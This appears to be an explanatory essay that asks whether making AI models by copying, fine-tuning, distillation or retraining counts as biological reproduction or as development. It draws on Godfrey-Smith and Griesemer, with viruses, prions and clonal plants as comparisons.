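# Whether fine-tuning, distillation and retraining count as reproduction or as development

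## How one AI model is made from another, and what reproduction means

In biology, an individual reproduces when it produces a new individual, and it develops when it changes while remaining the same individual. The distinction is clear in most animals, where laying an egg is reproduction and growing from a chick into a hen is development. It is harder to apply to AI models. Developers now make most new models from existing ones by copying a file, training an old model further, or training a new model on text that an old one produced. In each case, it is an open question whether the result is a new individual, an offspring, or the earlier model at a later stage.

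Many models are made this way. The company Hugging Face hosts the largest public collection of models, which held more than 2 million in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the biologist Giorgio Gilestro (2026) puts the number above 3 million by 2026 and says most of them were built from a few large originals.

### What happened to Olmo 3

Olmo 3 7B is a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released it in late 2025, along with its training data, code and intermediate versions (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Outsiders can therefore trace what went into the model and what others have since made from it.

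Olmo 3 7B, like nearly all current AI models, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the model's roughly 6.8 billion weights determine how it behaves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights in response to the model's mistakes. Before training, the weights hold starting values, usually random, called the initialization, and the network's output is noise.

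In one training step, a program feeds the network a batch of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In its simplest form the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after step $t$, $L$ measures the error on the batch, $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the shift. For Olmo 3 7B one step covered about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists seven of the model's checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from step 0 to step 1,413,814, where the first stage of training ended. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen largely for mathematics,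 code and reasoning, the other on 50 billion tokens meant to help with long documents. The outcome was a base model: broadly trained, not yet specialized for anything, and suitable for making other models.

Nobody calls the checkpoint at step 2,000 the parent of the checkpoint at step 12,000, because they are the same model at different stages of training. But most ways of making one model from another use this same kind of training step. They differ in where the starting weights $\theta_0$ come from and what data go into the loss $L$.

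Copying a model requires no training. The weights are numbers, and the copy has the same ones as the original, which remains unchanged on its own disk. For *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), researchers downloaded Olmo 3 7B and several other models from Hugging Face in September and October 2026. They recorded a snapshot hash for each, a code that identifies one exact version of the files.

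Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) fine-tuned the Olmo 3 7B base on data drawn from a collection of about 2.15 million examples that the Allen Institute had published for this purpose. The new model's starting weights, $\theta_0$, are the base model's final weights, which training then changes. The institute had also made three kinds of model from its base this way: one that writes out its reasoning before answering, one that answers directly, and one for research on training by reward. Fine-tuning can take much less time than training the base. For the larger, 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of work on the base and about 9 on everything after it, including repeated runs to find good settings.

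Fine-tuning takes fewer resources when it leaves the old weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual method, LoRA. A layer's weights form a table $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Training leaves $W$ frozen and adds a correction $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds almost 17 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together hold about 131,000 when $r = 16$. Gilestro compares the base to a shared textbook and the adapter to one specialist's notes in the margin. In one of his experiments, each new model started with its predecessor's adapter, unchanged, which was then trained on a further skill. Each model therefore began with both the common base and whatever its predecessor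 had added.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Bengio and colleagues define the teacher as the more powerful of the two, though it need not be the larger. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), the version of Olmo 3 7B that answers directly produced solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and the researchers then trained the Olmo 3 7B base on those solutions. The teacher was the same size as the student and was itself a fine-tuned form of that base, so the new model got its starting weights from the base and its training solutions from the fine-tuned version. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* describes a purer case, in which no weights could carry over because the student was a network of a different design with 8,500 weights, while the teachers had between 53 and 111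 million. The student learned only from the teacher's outputs and the correct answers to the same problems.

Retraining from scratch also begins with new random weights, but reuses an earlier model's data or methods. The Allen Institute's next model, Olmo Hybrid, is close to a textbook example. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the Olmo 3 layers that compare words across a text with layers of another type, then trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens. They reused none of Olmo 3's weights, but kept most of its settings, used the data prepared for the second stage of training its 32-billion-weight version, and tried its fine-tuning recipe at the end. The new model was still far from a duplicate, as it needed 49% fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

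Olmo is unusual in that anyone can check this. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements about training data, computing and methods. The 27 releases with public weights but little else met an average of 5.19 requirements, and none gave enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct the training data. When a company behind one of these releases brings out a new version, the public often cannot tell what it took from the previous one. Islam and Zaman's chart connects successive releases with lines, but they warn that the lines do not imply that one model derives from another.

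### Godfrey-Smith's starting analysis

The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, begins his discussion of reproduction with an account close to common sense. Reproduction occurs when a new individual comes about mainly through the causal role of one or more particular earlier individuals, its parents, which are of the same kind as it in a broad sense of "kind". He calls this account shallow but reasonable, and notes that its criteria could apply to things that are not biological.

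The analysis defines reproduction mostly by what it excludes. It excludes growth, because a larger oak is not a new oak, and anything that appears without definite parents. It also excludes waste and artifacts, such as a spider's web, because a web is not another spider.

All three exclusions have counterparts among models. The step from one checkpoint to the next in a single training run looks like growth. A model's answers, such as a page of solved equations, are artifacts because they are not language models themselves. But someone can train another model on that page, and the artifact is then the only link between two things that are arguably of the same kind, though it is not obvious that a network of 8,500 weights is the same kind of thing as one with 100 million. A base model that starts from random numbers and the writing of millions of people seems to have no definite parents. But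 developers increasingly add machine-written text to the training data, as the Allen Institute did when it fine-tuned Olmo 3 to reason, and "mainly" sets no threshold for how large a contribution makes a parent.

Machine learning researchers also describe models as parents and children, but they define these terms differently for different purposes, so their usage does not settle what counts as reproduction. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a tree of models in which the root is a base model and every other model has exactly one parent, the model whose weights its fine-tuning started from. By that definition, a student model that starts from random weights has no parent, and Olmo Hybrid is the root of a new tree. Gilestro also counts inheritance through data, and treats training a new model on a single predecessor's output as asexual reproduction,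 which makes the same student a child of that predecessor.

### Why the count matters

Godfrey-Smith argues that what counts as reproduction is more than a choice of words, because fitness and heritability both presuppose an answer. An individual's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it leaves, and heritability is the extent to which differences among parents reappear among their offspring. Nobody can measure either before deciding which things are offspring and whose they are.

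A model's fitness, meaning its number of offspring, depends on which derivatives count. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. The tree of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 held 147 models over five generations. The base model had 18 direct "children", of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations, versions with the weights rounded to save memory. Granite's fitness is 18 if every derivative counts, 5 if quantizations are treated as the same model, and zero if fine-tuning is also treated as development. A student trained purely on Granite's answers would not be counted in any of these cases, because the links record only fine-tuning, quantization, adapters and merges (models that combine the weights of several others). Much larger totals depend on the same choice. Hugging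 Face's open-model report, as quoted by Constellation Research, attributes 151,448 derivatives to the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, with another 180 to 210 added a day through the first seven months of 2026.

The case for heritability is just as uncertain. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same model resemble each other more, on average, than either resembles the original. They conclude that "mutation" in these model families is fast and runs in consistent directions. But they compared the labels and descriptions that developers attach to models, such as license, language and task, which are weak evidence about the weights. Interpreting the results as inheritance also assumes that a fine-tune is a child of the original model. If fine-tunes are later stages of one model, the results describe how models change with age and don't measure inheritance.

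### Four questions for every case

Godfrey-Smith does not expect his three criteria to give clear yes-or-no answers. He argues for a permissive view in which reproduction varies in degree and along several dimensions, and processes that merely resemble it can be enough for Darwinian evolution. It is therefore more useful to examine the features of a case separately than to ask whether it counts as reproduction.

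One test for reproduction is whether there is a new thing that can be counted beside the old one. If a laboratory continues training a model and saves over the previous file, there is still one model, but if somebody downloads the file and trains the download, there are two. For Godfrey-Smith, two individuals can be perfect duplicates, provided we know "who came from who" and roughly where one ends and the next begins. Counting can still be hard in plants that spread by runners, where biologists disagree over whether a new shoot is a new plant or more of the old one.

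Philosophers disagree about what an offspring must take from its parent. James Griesemer, whose account is the main rival to Godfrey-Smith's, holds that an offspring must be made from parts of its parent and must then develop. Godfrey-Smith requires neither. What an AI model takes from its parent can range from every weight, to a few thousand pages of output, to a list of data sources. It is also unclear whether weights can count as parts in Griesemer's sense, because a download transfers a pattern of numbers and no piece of the original machine.

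A copied model can do everything the original can as soon as it is downloaded, whereas Olmo Hybrid had to be trained on trillions of tokens before it could do anything. So another question is *whether the new thing must build up its capacities*. For Griesemer, the capacity that matters most is the ability to reproduce in turn. That criterion is awkward to apply to models, because no model in these examples makes another by itself; people and their computers do the copying and training. A usable substitute is to ask whether the new model can serve as the source of further models immediately or only after training of its own.

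Natural selection requires that differences between parents reappear in what they produce. In Godfrey-Smith's example, a strawberry plant's runners vary, differ in how many runners they put out in turn, and pass on their differences. Resemblance alone cannot establish inheritance, because two unrelated models trained on the same web pages will also be alike in many ways. Inheritance can be tested by altering the old model, making a new one from it by the same procedure as before, and checking whether the alteration appears in the new model.

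## Retroviruses and prions: offspring that contain no part of their parent

Griesemer and Godfrey-Smith disagree most sharply over whether an offspring must take matter from its parent. Viruses are their main test case, because a new virus particle can closely resemble an earlier one and contain none of its matter. A downloaded AI model is related to its original in much the same way, so most of the arguments about viruses also apply to files.

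### Griesemer's definition

James Griesemer, a philosopher at the University of California, Davis, defines reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity", a phrase that Godfrey-Smith quotes. Griesemer explains the terms in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance* (2000).

Multiplication is an increase in the number of individuals. It can happen by copying, in which the copy gets its structure from the original but none of its matter, or with material overlap, in which some parts of the new individual were once parts of the old one. Griesemer compares a photocopy of a painting, which may show the whole picture but contains none of the original paint or canvas, with half of the torn canvas, which shows only half the picture but is entirely original material. Organisms multiply with overlap. When a bacterium divides, everything the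 two new cells start with was part of the old cell, and an animal embryo starts from an egg and a sperm that were parts of its parents.

A propagule is the piece of the parent that starts the offspring, such as an egg or a seed. For Griesemer, the parts that pass to the offspring must be organized and must give it the capacity to develop. Cutting a loaf of bread in half therefore does not count as reproduction, even though both halves consist entirely of the original loaf.

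Development here means only gaining the capacity to reproduce, and it need not involve an embryo, growth or an adult shape. A newborn mouse cannot reproduce, but its parents have given it what it needs to develop that capacity. The definition therefore refers to itself, because to reproduce is to make things that can become able to reproduce. Griesemer accepts this and calls the definition recursive. A mouse develops through the reproduction of its cells, and each new cell must in turn grow and duplicate its chromosomes before it can divide. This chain of development and reproduction ends with things that can reproduce as soon as they exist, a condition he calls null development. His candidate for such a thing is a cycle of chemical reactions in which any of the molecules can regenerate the whole cycle without a change to its own structure.

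Griesemer does not require offspring to resemble their parents in any particular trait. Wingless parents can have winged offspring. The only likeness he requires is that the offspring can come to reproduce too.

### The contrast with replicators

Griesemer developed this account as an alternative to one that puts copying first. For the biologist Richard Dawkins, the basic unit of evolution is the replicator, which is anything that is copied. Genes are his main example. In a 1980 essay, the philosopher David Hull paired the replicator with the interactor, typically an organism. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith 2000) credits that essay with introducing the distinction. Hull wrote that natural selection occurs when the spread and extinction of interactors cause some replicators to persist more than others (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Units and Levels of Selection*).

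In this picture, genes pass down the generations in an unbroken line and build a body in each generation that is not part of that line. Bodies affect which genes survive, but the copying could apparently go on without them. Griesemer objects that this leaves development out of heredity altogether.

He argues that copying a pattern alone requires more from the surroundings than passing on material does. A photocopier is more complex than the sheet of paper it copies. It has to hold the entire pattern of the original as electric charge on its drum and then lay that pattern down on new paper, and it needs repair staff and parts to keep working. Because nothing physical passes from the original to the copy, the surroundings must already contain everything needed to turn one into the other. A blueprint is likewise useless to a receiver who does not already know how to build from it. An egg depends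 less on its surroundings because it carries much of the necessary machinery with it. A theory that mentions only the pattern assumes this machinery exists, but each generation has to build it again, and building it is development.

Griesemer treats replication as a special case of inheritance. He defines inheritance as reproduction in which the mechanisms of development are products of evolution, and replication as inheritance in which those mechanisms use a code, as DNA does. DNA meets his condition of material overlap because its two strands separate and each serves as the template for a new partner, so each new molecule contains half of the old one. He also argues that accuracy cannot be part of the definition of heredity, because accurate copying is a product of evolution and things must have inherited traits inaccurately before it evolved.

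### Three cases without overlap

Godfrey-Smith calls it "formal reproduction" when a parent determines the structure of its offspring but contributes no matter. Aristotle thought fathers gave their offspring no material, only a special kind of heat. Godfrey-Smith suspects the notion of a separate power to give form has done biology more harm than good, but he finds it useful for a few things smaller than a cell.

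The clearest example of offspring that contain no part of their parent is the retrovirus, a virus whose genes consist of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. HIV is a retrovirus, and the journal Inference (2019) describes its life cycle. Spikes on the virus's surface attach to a cell, the membranes of the virus and the cell fuse, and the viral core enters. An enzyme then builds a DNA version of the viral RNA, a step called reverse transcription. Another enzyme inserts this DNA, now called a provirus, into the cell's own DNA. The cell's machinery reads the provirus like any other gene and produces new viral RNA. The cell uses most of this RNA to make viral proteins, and some of it goes into new particles as their genes.

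The cell therefore makes both the RNA and the protein of every new particle. Godfrey-Smith concedes that a stray molecule from the old particle may occasionally end up in a new one, especially since retroviruses bring their own enzyme for reverse transcription. But this could happen in only a small share of the offspring, and the process does not depend on it.

A LINE transposon is a stretch of DNA that can insert copies of itself into the genome it belongs to. The cell transcribes it into RNA and uses the RNA to make a couple of proteins, which immediately bind to that same RNA molecule. The proteins carry the RNA back into the nucleus, cut a chromosome, and write the sequence into the gap as DNA. The original element stays where it was, so the genome gains a copy. Human genomes contain many such copies.

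The transposon multiplies in two ways. When a cell divides, it copies the transposon along with the rest of its DNA, and each new DNA molecule keeps half of the old matter. When the transposon spreads through RNA, the new element gets its sequence from the old one but none of its matter. Only the first way meets Griesemer's requirement of material overlap, even though both can produce the same sequence.

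A prion is a protein that has folded into an abnormal shape and can make other proteins of the same kind refold in the same way. Prions cause mad cow disease. The "offspring" is a protein that already exists before the "parent" reaches it, with its own matter and its own sequence of amino acids, the units that make up a protein. It gets only its abnormal shape from the prion.

### Godfrey-Smith's objections

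Godfrey-Smith agrees that material overlap is an important feature of many kinds of reproduction, but he thinks it is too narrow a requirement for a general theory of evolution. Retroviruses such as HIV do not meet it, yet they undoubtedly evolve. They vary, they pass small variations on reliably, and it is clear which particle came from which. He also argues that nothing in the logic of natural selection requires parents to contribute matter. He concedes that formal reproduction is rare and depends on other things, such as cells, that reproduce in the ordinary way.

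In his 2000 paper, Griesemer allows that some cultural practices may evolve by copying alone, given variation and differences in fitness. He calls such evolution non-biological because he thinks material overlap gives the word "biological" its meaning. A merely possible case of evolution by copying is therefore no objection to his view. HIV would be an objection if it lacked overlap, because his definition would then class its evolution with the spread of a custom rather than with the evolution of bacteria. That would be hard to defend, and Griesemer instead argues that HIV does have material overlap.

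Godfrey-Smith's other objection concerns development. He writes that perhaps viruses develop, but that to say so is "pushing the concept pretty hard", and that one virus gives rise to another in a way that is enough for evolution in any case. But if development means gaining the capacity to reproduce, HIV is a plain example of a virus that develops. A new HIV particle cannot infect anything until its inner shell, which starts as a sphere, rearranges itself into a cone. *A Hybrid Gag Lattice as a Structural Intermediate in HIV-1 Maturation* describes this change and reports an intermediate form, found using electron microscopy on frozen samples, in which one end of the shell protein had already taken on a mature arrangement and the other had not. The researchers saw this form both in particles from human cells and in assemblies they had made themselves.

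The second half of the objection still stands, because selection would work just as well on virus particles that left the cell ready to infect. Griesemer could describe such particles as cases of null development, but the development requirement would then exclude very little.

Godfrey-Smith wants a permissive account of reproduction, yet he calls the prion "very dubious as a case of reproduction", because it seems to reshape something that was already there. Refolding increases the number of prions but not the number of protein molecules. His starting analysis requires the production of a new individual, and whether refolding produces one depends on whether we are counting prions or proteins. He doesn't settle the question, remarking only that reproduction can shade into transformation just as it shades into growth in the aspen, where one root system sends up many trunks.

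Griesemer's terms describe this more precisely, though he may not have intended them to be used this way. The refolded protein contains no part of the prion, so there is no material overlap, but it gains the ability to refold other proteins. If refolding others counts as reproducing, this change fits his definition of development, and the molecule that develops existed before the prion refolded it. Distillation will raise the same question of whether the change is reproduction or development, because the student may already be a working model before the teacher's outputs change it.

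### Griesemer's reply on HIV

Griesemer (2013) responds to this challenge in a conference abstract, *Scaffolded Development*, by describing HIV-1, the main type of HIV, as a reproducer. He bases his argument on scaffolding, which he defines as any interaction that helps a developing thing gain a capacity it would otherwise gain more slowly, with more difficulty, with lower probability or not at all. He argues that HIV depends on scaffolding to develop, and that the material relations between parent and offspring are far more complex than a division into matter and form can capture.

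Griesemer gave the details in a 2014 chapter of *Developing Scaffolds in Evolution, Culture, and Cognition*. According to Halfmann's review of the book, he treats the host cell as the scaffold and finds the overlap in hybrid molecules that are part RNA and part DNA. These form during reverse transcription, when an enzyme builds a strand of DNA along the viral RNA. The two strands are briefly one molecule, half old and half new, until the RNA breaks down and a second DNA strand takes its place. The hybrid therefore contains part of the particle that entered the cell, and the finished provirus contains part of the hybrid.

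This shows that matter passes from each of these stages to the next, but not that it passes from parent to offspring, because the provirus contains none of the RNA that came in with the particle. Later, when the cell makes new viral RNA from the provirus, the growing strand also takes none of the DNA, but only pairs with it briefly and then separates. To say that the DNA and the new RNA share parts, Griesemer would have to count this temporary contact as sharing.

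Griesemer moves in that direction in a later paper, *Towards a theory of Extended Development* (in Fusco 2019, *Perspectives on Evolutionary and Developmental Biology*). He proposes that the unit of development may be a "strange hybrid entity" made up of the developing thing and its scaffold. His example is the green sea slug *Elysia chlorotica*, whose larvae need the threads of a certain alga to turn into juveniles. The juveniles then eat the alga, keep its chloroplasts inside their own cells, and live partly by photosynthesis for the rest of their roughly ten-month lives. If researchers take a young slug away from the alga within about the first six days, it stops developing. Griesemer concludes that parts of the surroundings can temporarily become parts of the thing that develops.

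If we apply this to HIV, the parent is the infected cell, virus and host together, and there is clear overlap because new particles consist of material from that cell. But this overlap doesn't explain inheritance. If a mutation makes one virus resistant to a drug, its offspring are resistant because the cell has copied the altered sequence, regardless of which of the cell's atoms went into them. To say that the matter comes mostly from the host while the heritable differences come from the virus, we need the distinction between matter and form that Griesemer wanted to replace. Godfrey-Smith therefore has the stronger argument about retroviruses, although Griesemer is right that the virus depends on a great deal of machinery that a description of its sequence leaves out.

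### What could overlap mean for a file?

When somebody downloads Olmo 3 7B, a server reads the stored weights and sends them over a network as signals, and the receiving computer sets its own storage to match. No matter passes between them. On a strict reading of material overlap, downloading, like photocopying, therefore multiplies the model without reproducing it.

Griesemer wrote his paper before anyone shared models this way, but he discusses electronic messages. He says they can be simple only because the sender, the receiver and the channel between them are complex, and he distinguishes transfers of energy from transfers of matter. He adds that sending data over the internet has quite different dynamics from mailing floppy disks. Mailing a disk does move matter, but writing the file onto the disk beforehand passes on only a pattern.

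Two stored models can share physical material, though the example is unusual. Many servers keep the same file on two mirrored drives so that no data is lost if one fails. If a technician moves one drive from a server that stores a model's weights to another computer, both machines have a complete set of weights, and each contains a drive from the original server. Both therefore share material with the original server, whereas a downloaded copy does not. But the moved file and a downloaded file can be identical in every bit and will then behave identically on the same equipment, so the difference doesn't affect anything people want to know about the models.

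Biologists have built artificial chromosomes modeled on those of baker's yeast, a case that closely resembles copying a file. *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?* draws on the dispute between Griesemer and Godfrey-Smith and concludes that synthetic genomes cannot belong to the lineage on which they were modeled. By the same reasoning, a downloaded model would be outside the lineage of its original, even if the copy were exact.

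The strict reading is consistent and faithful to Griesemer, but it cannot show which routes to a new model resemble reproduction and which resemble growth. Fine-tuned models, distilled students and models retrained from scratch all lack any physical part of an earlier model, so on this reading none of them is an offspring, and neither are any of the 18 "children" of IBM's Granite 3.1. The family trees on Hugging Face would be records of copying and alteration. This would not rule out evolution in models, since Griesemer allows for evolution by copying.

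He does suggest that where energy passes but matter does not, the thing that develops may be a whole cultural system, including the resources around the items that people copy. For AI, that might be a laboratory with its staff, data and computers. This is a reasonable unit to study, and it fits the fact that a file of weights does nothing until a suitable computer loads it. But knowing that a laboratory develops does not settle whether its latest model is the child of the previous one.

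A looser reading treats the weights themselves as the parts, so a new model overlaps with an old one to the extent that it contains the old one's weights. A copy contains all of them, and a model with a LoRA adapter contains all of them plus a small addition. A student with a different design and random starting weights contains none of them, and neither does Olmo Hybrid.

These distinctions are useful, but they use "overlap" in a different sense from Griesemer's. Two files share a weight when the same number is in the same place in both. That is sameness of structure, which Griesemer introduced material overlap to exclude. If shared numbers count as shared parts, then a photocopy shares parts with the painting it copies, and a new HIV particle shares a part with the old one because their RNA sequences match. In his 2019 chapter, Griesemer is open to the idea that systems of artifacts might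 develop, but he still requires material parts to pass from parent to offspring, and he contrasts this with views on which purely formal information is enough.

The looser reading also needs a rule for when two weights count as the same. Fine-tuning without an adapter can shift every weight slightly, so if only exact matches count, a fine-tuned model may have almost no overlap with its base even after short, gentle training. Quantization raises the same problem, because rounding changes most of the numbers but leaves the model's behavior much the same. If near matches count, someone has to decide how near, and overlap becomes a measure of similarity.

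Even perfect similarity between two models' weights would not show that one model had passed its weights to the other. If another laboratory repeated Olmo 3's whole training run from the same initialization, with the same data in the same order, it could arrive at the same weights without receiving them from the original model. (In practice small differences between machines would probably prevent this.) To exclude such a case, we have to add that the new model's weights must come from the old model's weights through some causal process, such as a download. But this requires only that one thing determine the structure of another, without giving it any matter, which is what Godfrey-Smith calls formal reproduction. Anyone who counts weights as parts on this basis has abandoned Griesemer's position and has no reason to deny that HIV reproduces in the same way.

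## Aspens and dandelions: when growth looks like reproduction

A new virus particle is clearly separate from its parent, and the dispute is over what it must take from that parent. Many plants present the reverse problem. A strawberry plant sends out a runner, and the tip takes root and grows into a new plant from the old one's living tissue. The new plant meets both of Griesemer's conditions, since it began as part of its parent and will eventually put out runners of its own. But a new branch on an oak also began as part of the tree and will eventually bear acorns. The difference, if there is one, is that only the runner adds to the number of individuals. Botanists have argued for decades over whether that is so, and the same doubt arises over AI models that developers train further.

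### Trunks, runners and seeds without sex

A grove of quaking aspen (*Populus tremuloides*) can start from one seed. The first tree's roots spread sideways and send up shoots, which grow into trees whose roots do the same. The best-known grove, Pando in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks on 43 hectares. Researchers used DNA fingerprinting in 2008 to confirm that the whole grove came from a single seed, according to Utah State University's *Genetic Issues and Pando*.

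The standard terms come from the botanist John Harper (1977). A ramet is one physically coherent plant, such as a single aspen tree, that another plant has produced by growth rather than from a fertilized egg. A genet is everything that has developed from one fertilized egg, however many ramets that includes. Pando is therefore one genet with some 47,000 ramets. In *Plant individuality* (2012), the philosopher of biology Ellen Clarke notes that some readers take "genet" to imply that all the parts have the same genes. She defines it by origin instead, because whatever grows from a fertilized egg rarely stays genetically uniform for long.

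In strawberries and violets, the new ramet grows its own roots, and the runner is so thin that it easily breaks, leaving the two plants physically separate. Growers cause the same separation by taking cuttings. Godfrey-Smith notes that all the world's Red Delicious apple trees come from one tree in Iowa, which makes them ramets of a single genet spread over several continents.

Many dandelions make seeds without sex, a process called apomixis. The plant flowers and sets seed in the usual way, but no pollen fertilizes the egg, so the seedling has only its mother's genes. The seed blows away and grows elsewhere, with no physical connection to the parent plant.

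### The argument that all of this is growth

Some biologists hold that only genets count as individuals in evolution, and that making a new ramet is growth. This sounds odd when applied to a dandelion seed. The argument for this view starts with an oak and moves away from it in small steps.

We don't count the branches of an oak as separate trees, even though each one grows at its own tip and bears its own acorns. An aspen grove has much the same form, except that soil covers the parts that join the trunks. Without the soil, it would look something like a head of broccoli, a comparison that Clarke borrows in *Plant Individuality and Multilevel Selection Theory* from the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard. The number of individuals should not depend on whether we can see the connections, so if the oak is one individual, the grove is too.

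In the violet, the connection is a thinner runner that often breaks, but new plants arise by the same kind of growth whether or not the runner survives. It would be strange to say that a second violet came into existence when a deer stepped on the runner. The philosopher André Ariew and the geneticist Richard Lewontin therefore concluded in 2004 that if a tree is an individual, all the ramets of a violet together are also one individual.

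The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that dandelions grown from separate seeds can be parts of what he called an evolutionary individual. He described it as a long-lived plant whose parts are at any moment drifting as seeds, growing as young plants, dividing as flowering plants and dying. Natural selection could have produced a plant with all these parts joined, but Janzen thought the scattered arrangement works better given the kind of resource dandelions live on. He called the result "a very large tree with no investment in trunk", major branches or lasting roots. He said the same of aphids, which alternate between sexual and asexual reproduction.

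The botanist Robert Cook wrote in 1980 that a clone has one moment of conception, as a person does, and dies when its last stem dies.

### Testing the steps

The comparison between an oak's branches and the aspens in a grove is weaker than it looks. A branch cut from an oak will die, whereas an aspen that loses its connection to the grove usually survives unharmed. Clarke points out that these connections often break because roots rot, the ground subsides and animals burrow. Aspens also often graft their roots onto those of other genets. The root network can therefore leave out some trees of a genet and include trees from others, which makes it a poor guide to where one individual ends.

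So the oak and the aspen differ in how well their parts can live alone, as well as in how visible their connections are. The violet's parts are more independent still, and the dandelion's are completely independent. Each step in the argument is small, but together the steps can add up to a large difference. The series does show, however, that there is no obvious place to draw a sharp line between growth and reproduction.

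By the time the argument reaches the dandelion, no physical connection is left, and something else has to make the scattered plants one thing. The usual candidate is their genes. Godfrey-Smith states the underlying principle roughly as follows: reproduction requires a new individual, and a new individual must differ genetically from its parents. The biologist Root Gorelick (2012), in *Mitosis circumscribes individuals; sex creates new individuals*, defends a related view, which the title sums up. (Mitosis is ordinary cell division, in which each new cell gets a full set of the old cell's chromosomes.)

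Godfrey-Smith replies with the example of bacteria dividing and competing in a dish. Most divisions produce cells with little or no genetic change. According to the principle, those divisions are growth, and the dish holds a few large, scattered individuals that reproduce only when a mutation occurs. Viruses too would reproduce only when they mutated or recombined. But bacteria and viruses clearly evolve, so the kind of reproduction that evolution by natural selection needs cannot depend on genetic novelty. The principle would also imply that identical twins are one person growing in two places. Godfrey-Smith mentions this but puts little weight on it, since sounding strange is a less serious problem for a theory than ruling out the evolution of bacteria.

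Someone who sides with Janzen could limit the principle to plants and animals. When a single cell divides, something new has clearly appeared, but a body of many cells also grows by cell division, so we need another sign that a new individual has begun. Sex is a good one, because a child cannot be a mere continuation of both its parents. Godfrey-Smith grants the attraction of this limit, but a rule that covers only some living things cannot be a general account of reproduction. Counting one individual for each fertilized egg does not help either. Bacteria have no fertilized eggs, so the rule would either not apply to them or count everything descended from the first bacterium as one individual.

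His own standard is the looser one behind his strawberry example. If ramets vary and pass on their differences, selection can act on them, whatever we call the process. If the ramets of one genet were exact genetic copies, some might still do better than others through luck or good soil, but they would pass no genetic advantage to the next ramet. Such differences would do little to weaken Janzen's picture of one big plant.

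### How much the parts of a clone differ

They are not exact copies, and a short calculation shows why. Godfrey-Smith does it for human cells, with figures that he warns are artificially precise. Each time a cell divides, the chance of a copying error at any one position in the DNA is about 3 in 10 billion. A human cell has about 6 billion positions, so the expected number of new errors per division is

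$$(3 \times 10^{-10}) \times (6 \times 10^{9}) = 1.8$$

Now take two cells in the same body whose last common ancestor was 40 divisions ago. Errors have built up along both lines of descent, which gives

$$2 \times 40 \times 1.8 = 144$$

differences between them. This counts only changes to single positions, most of which fall outside the parts of the DNA that code for proteins, and it assumes that the errors do not affect whether a cell survives. Some short repeated stretches of DNA change much more often. One model that he cites suggests about 50 new mutations in them at every division. Hardly any two cells in a human body are likely to be genetically identical.

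In humans and most other animals, few of these differences pass to offspring. The cells that will become eggs and sperm separate from the rest early in life, so a mutation in a skin cell cannot reach a child. Plants do not set these cells aside early. The shoot tips that produce leaves and wood later produce flowers too, and a mutation in a root can reach every trunk that grows from it.

Beaulieu, Avila de Dios and Seymour (2026), in *Somatic selection shapes mutation accumulation in Citrus sinensis*, measured the result in a 149-year-old navel orange tree in Riverside, California. They sequenced the DNA of two adjacent leaves from each of 14 places in the canopy and found 12,025 mutations. Earlier studies of citrus had reported between 25 and 73. The new count is much higher mainly because the researchers read each stretch of DNA many times, against a more complete reference, and so could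 detect mutations present in only a small share of a leaf's cells. About 3,660 of the mutations appeared in both leaves of at least one pair, which means they arose in a growing tip and spread from there. When the researchers used these mutations to draw a family tree of the samples, it matched the tree's actual branching.

Cuttings pass such mutations on. Growers clone *Somei-Yoshino*, the most familiar of Japan's flowering cherries. *Propagation path of a flowering cherry (Cerasus × yedoensis) cultivar ‘Somei-Yoshino’* reports 684 mutations across 46 of these trees. Of those, 71 occurred in more than one tree, and the researchers used them to sort the trees into eight groups by descent. Four trees from one Tokyo park fell into four different groups. We can therefore sometimes tell which ramet came from which, even within one genet.

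A grapevine's growing tip has three layers of cells, each of which mostly produces more of the same layer. Pinot meunier, one of the three grapes traditionally used in champagne, is a close relative of Pinot noir with a mutation in the outermost layer that makes the vine smaller and its fruit ripen earlier. A cutting includes all three layers, so growers have preserved this mixture of mutant and non-mutant cells for centuries. As a result, a cell in the outer layer of a Pinot meunier vine in France is more closely related to the outer layer of one in New Zealand than to a cell in the layer beneath it. A seed could not carry the mixture because it starts from one cell, and some biologists think a new individual begins at that single-cell stage.

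A genet therefore has both variation and inheritance. Evidence of selection is harder to get. Beaulieu and colleagues looked for it in 199 sweet orange trees that all belong to one clonal line and together carry about 28,000 mutations. They compared mutations that cut a protein short, which usually do harm, with mutations that leave the protein unchanged. Selection seems to have removed some of the protein-shortening mutations, because they were rarer than chance would predict, both among the 199 trees and among the mutations that had spread within the old tree in Riverside.

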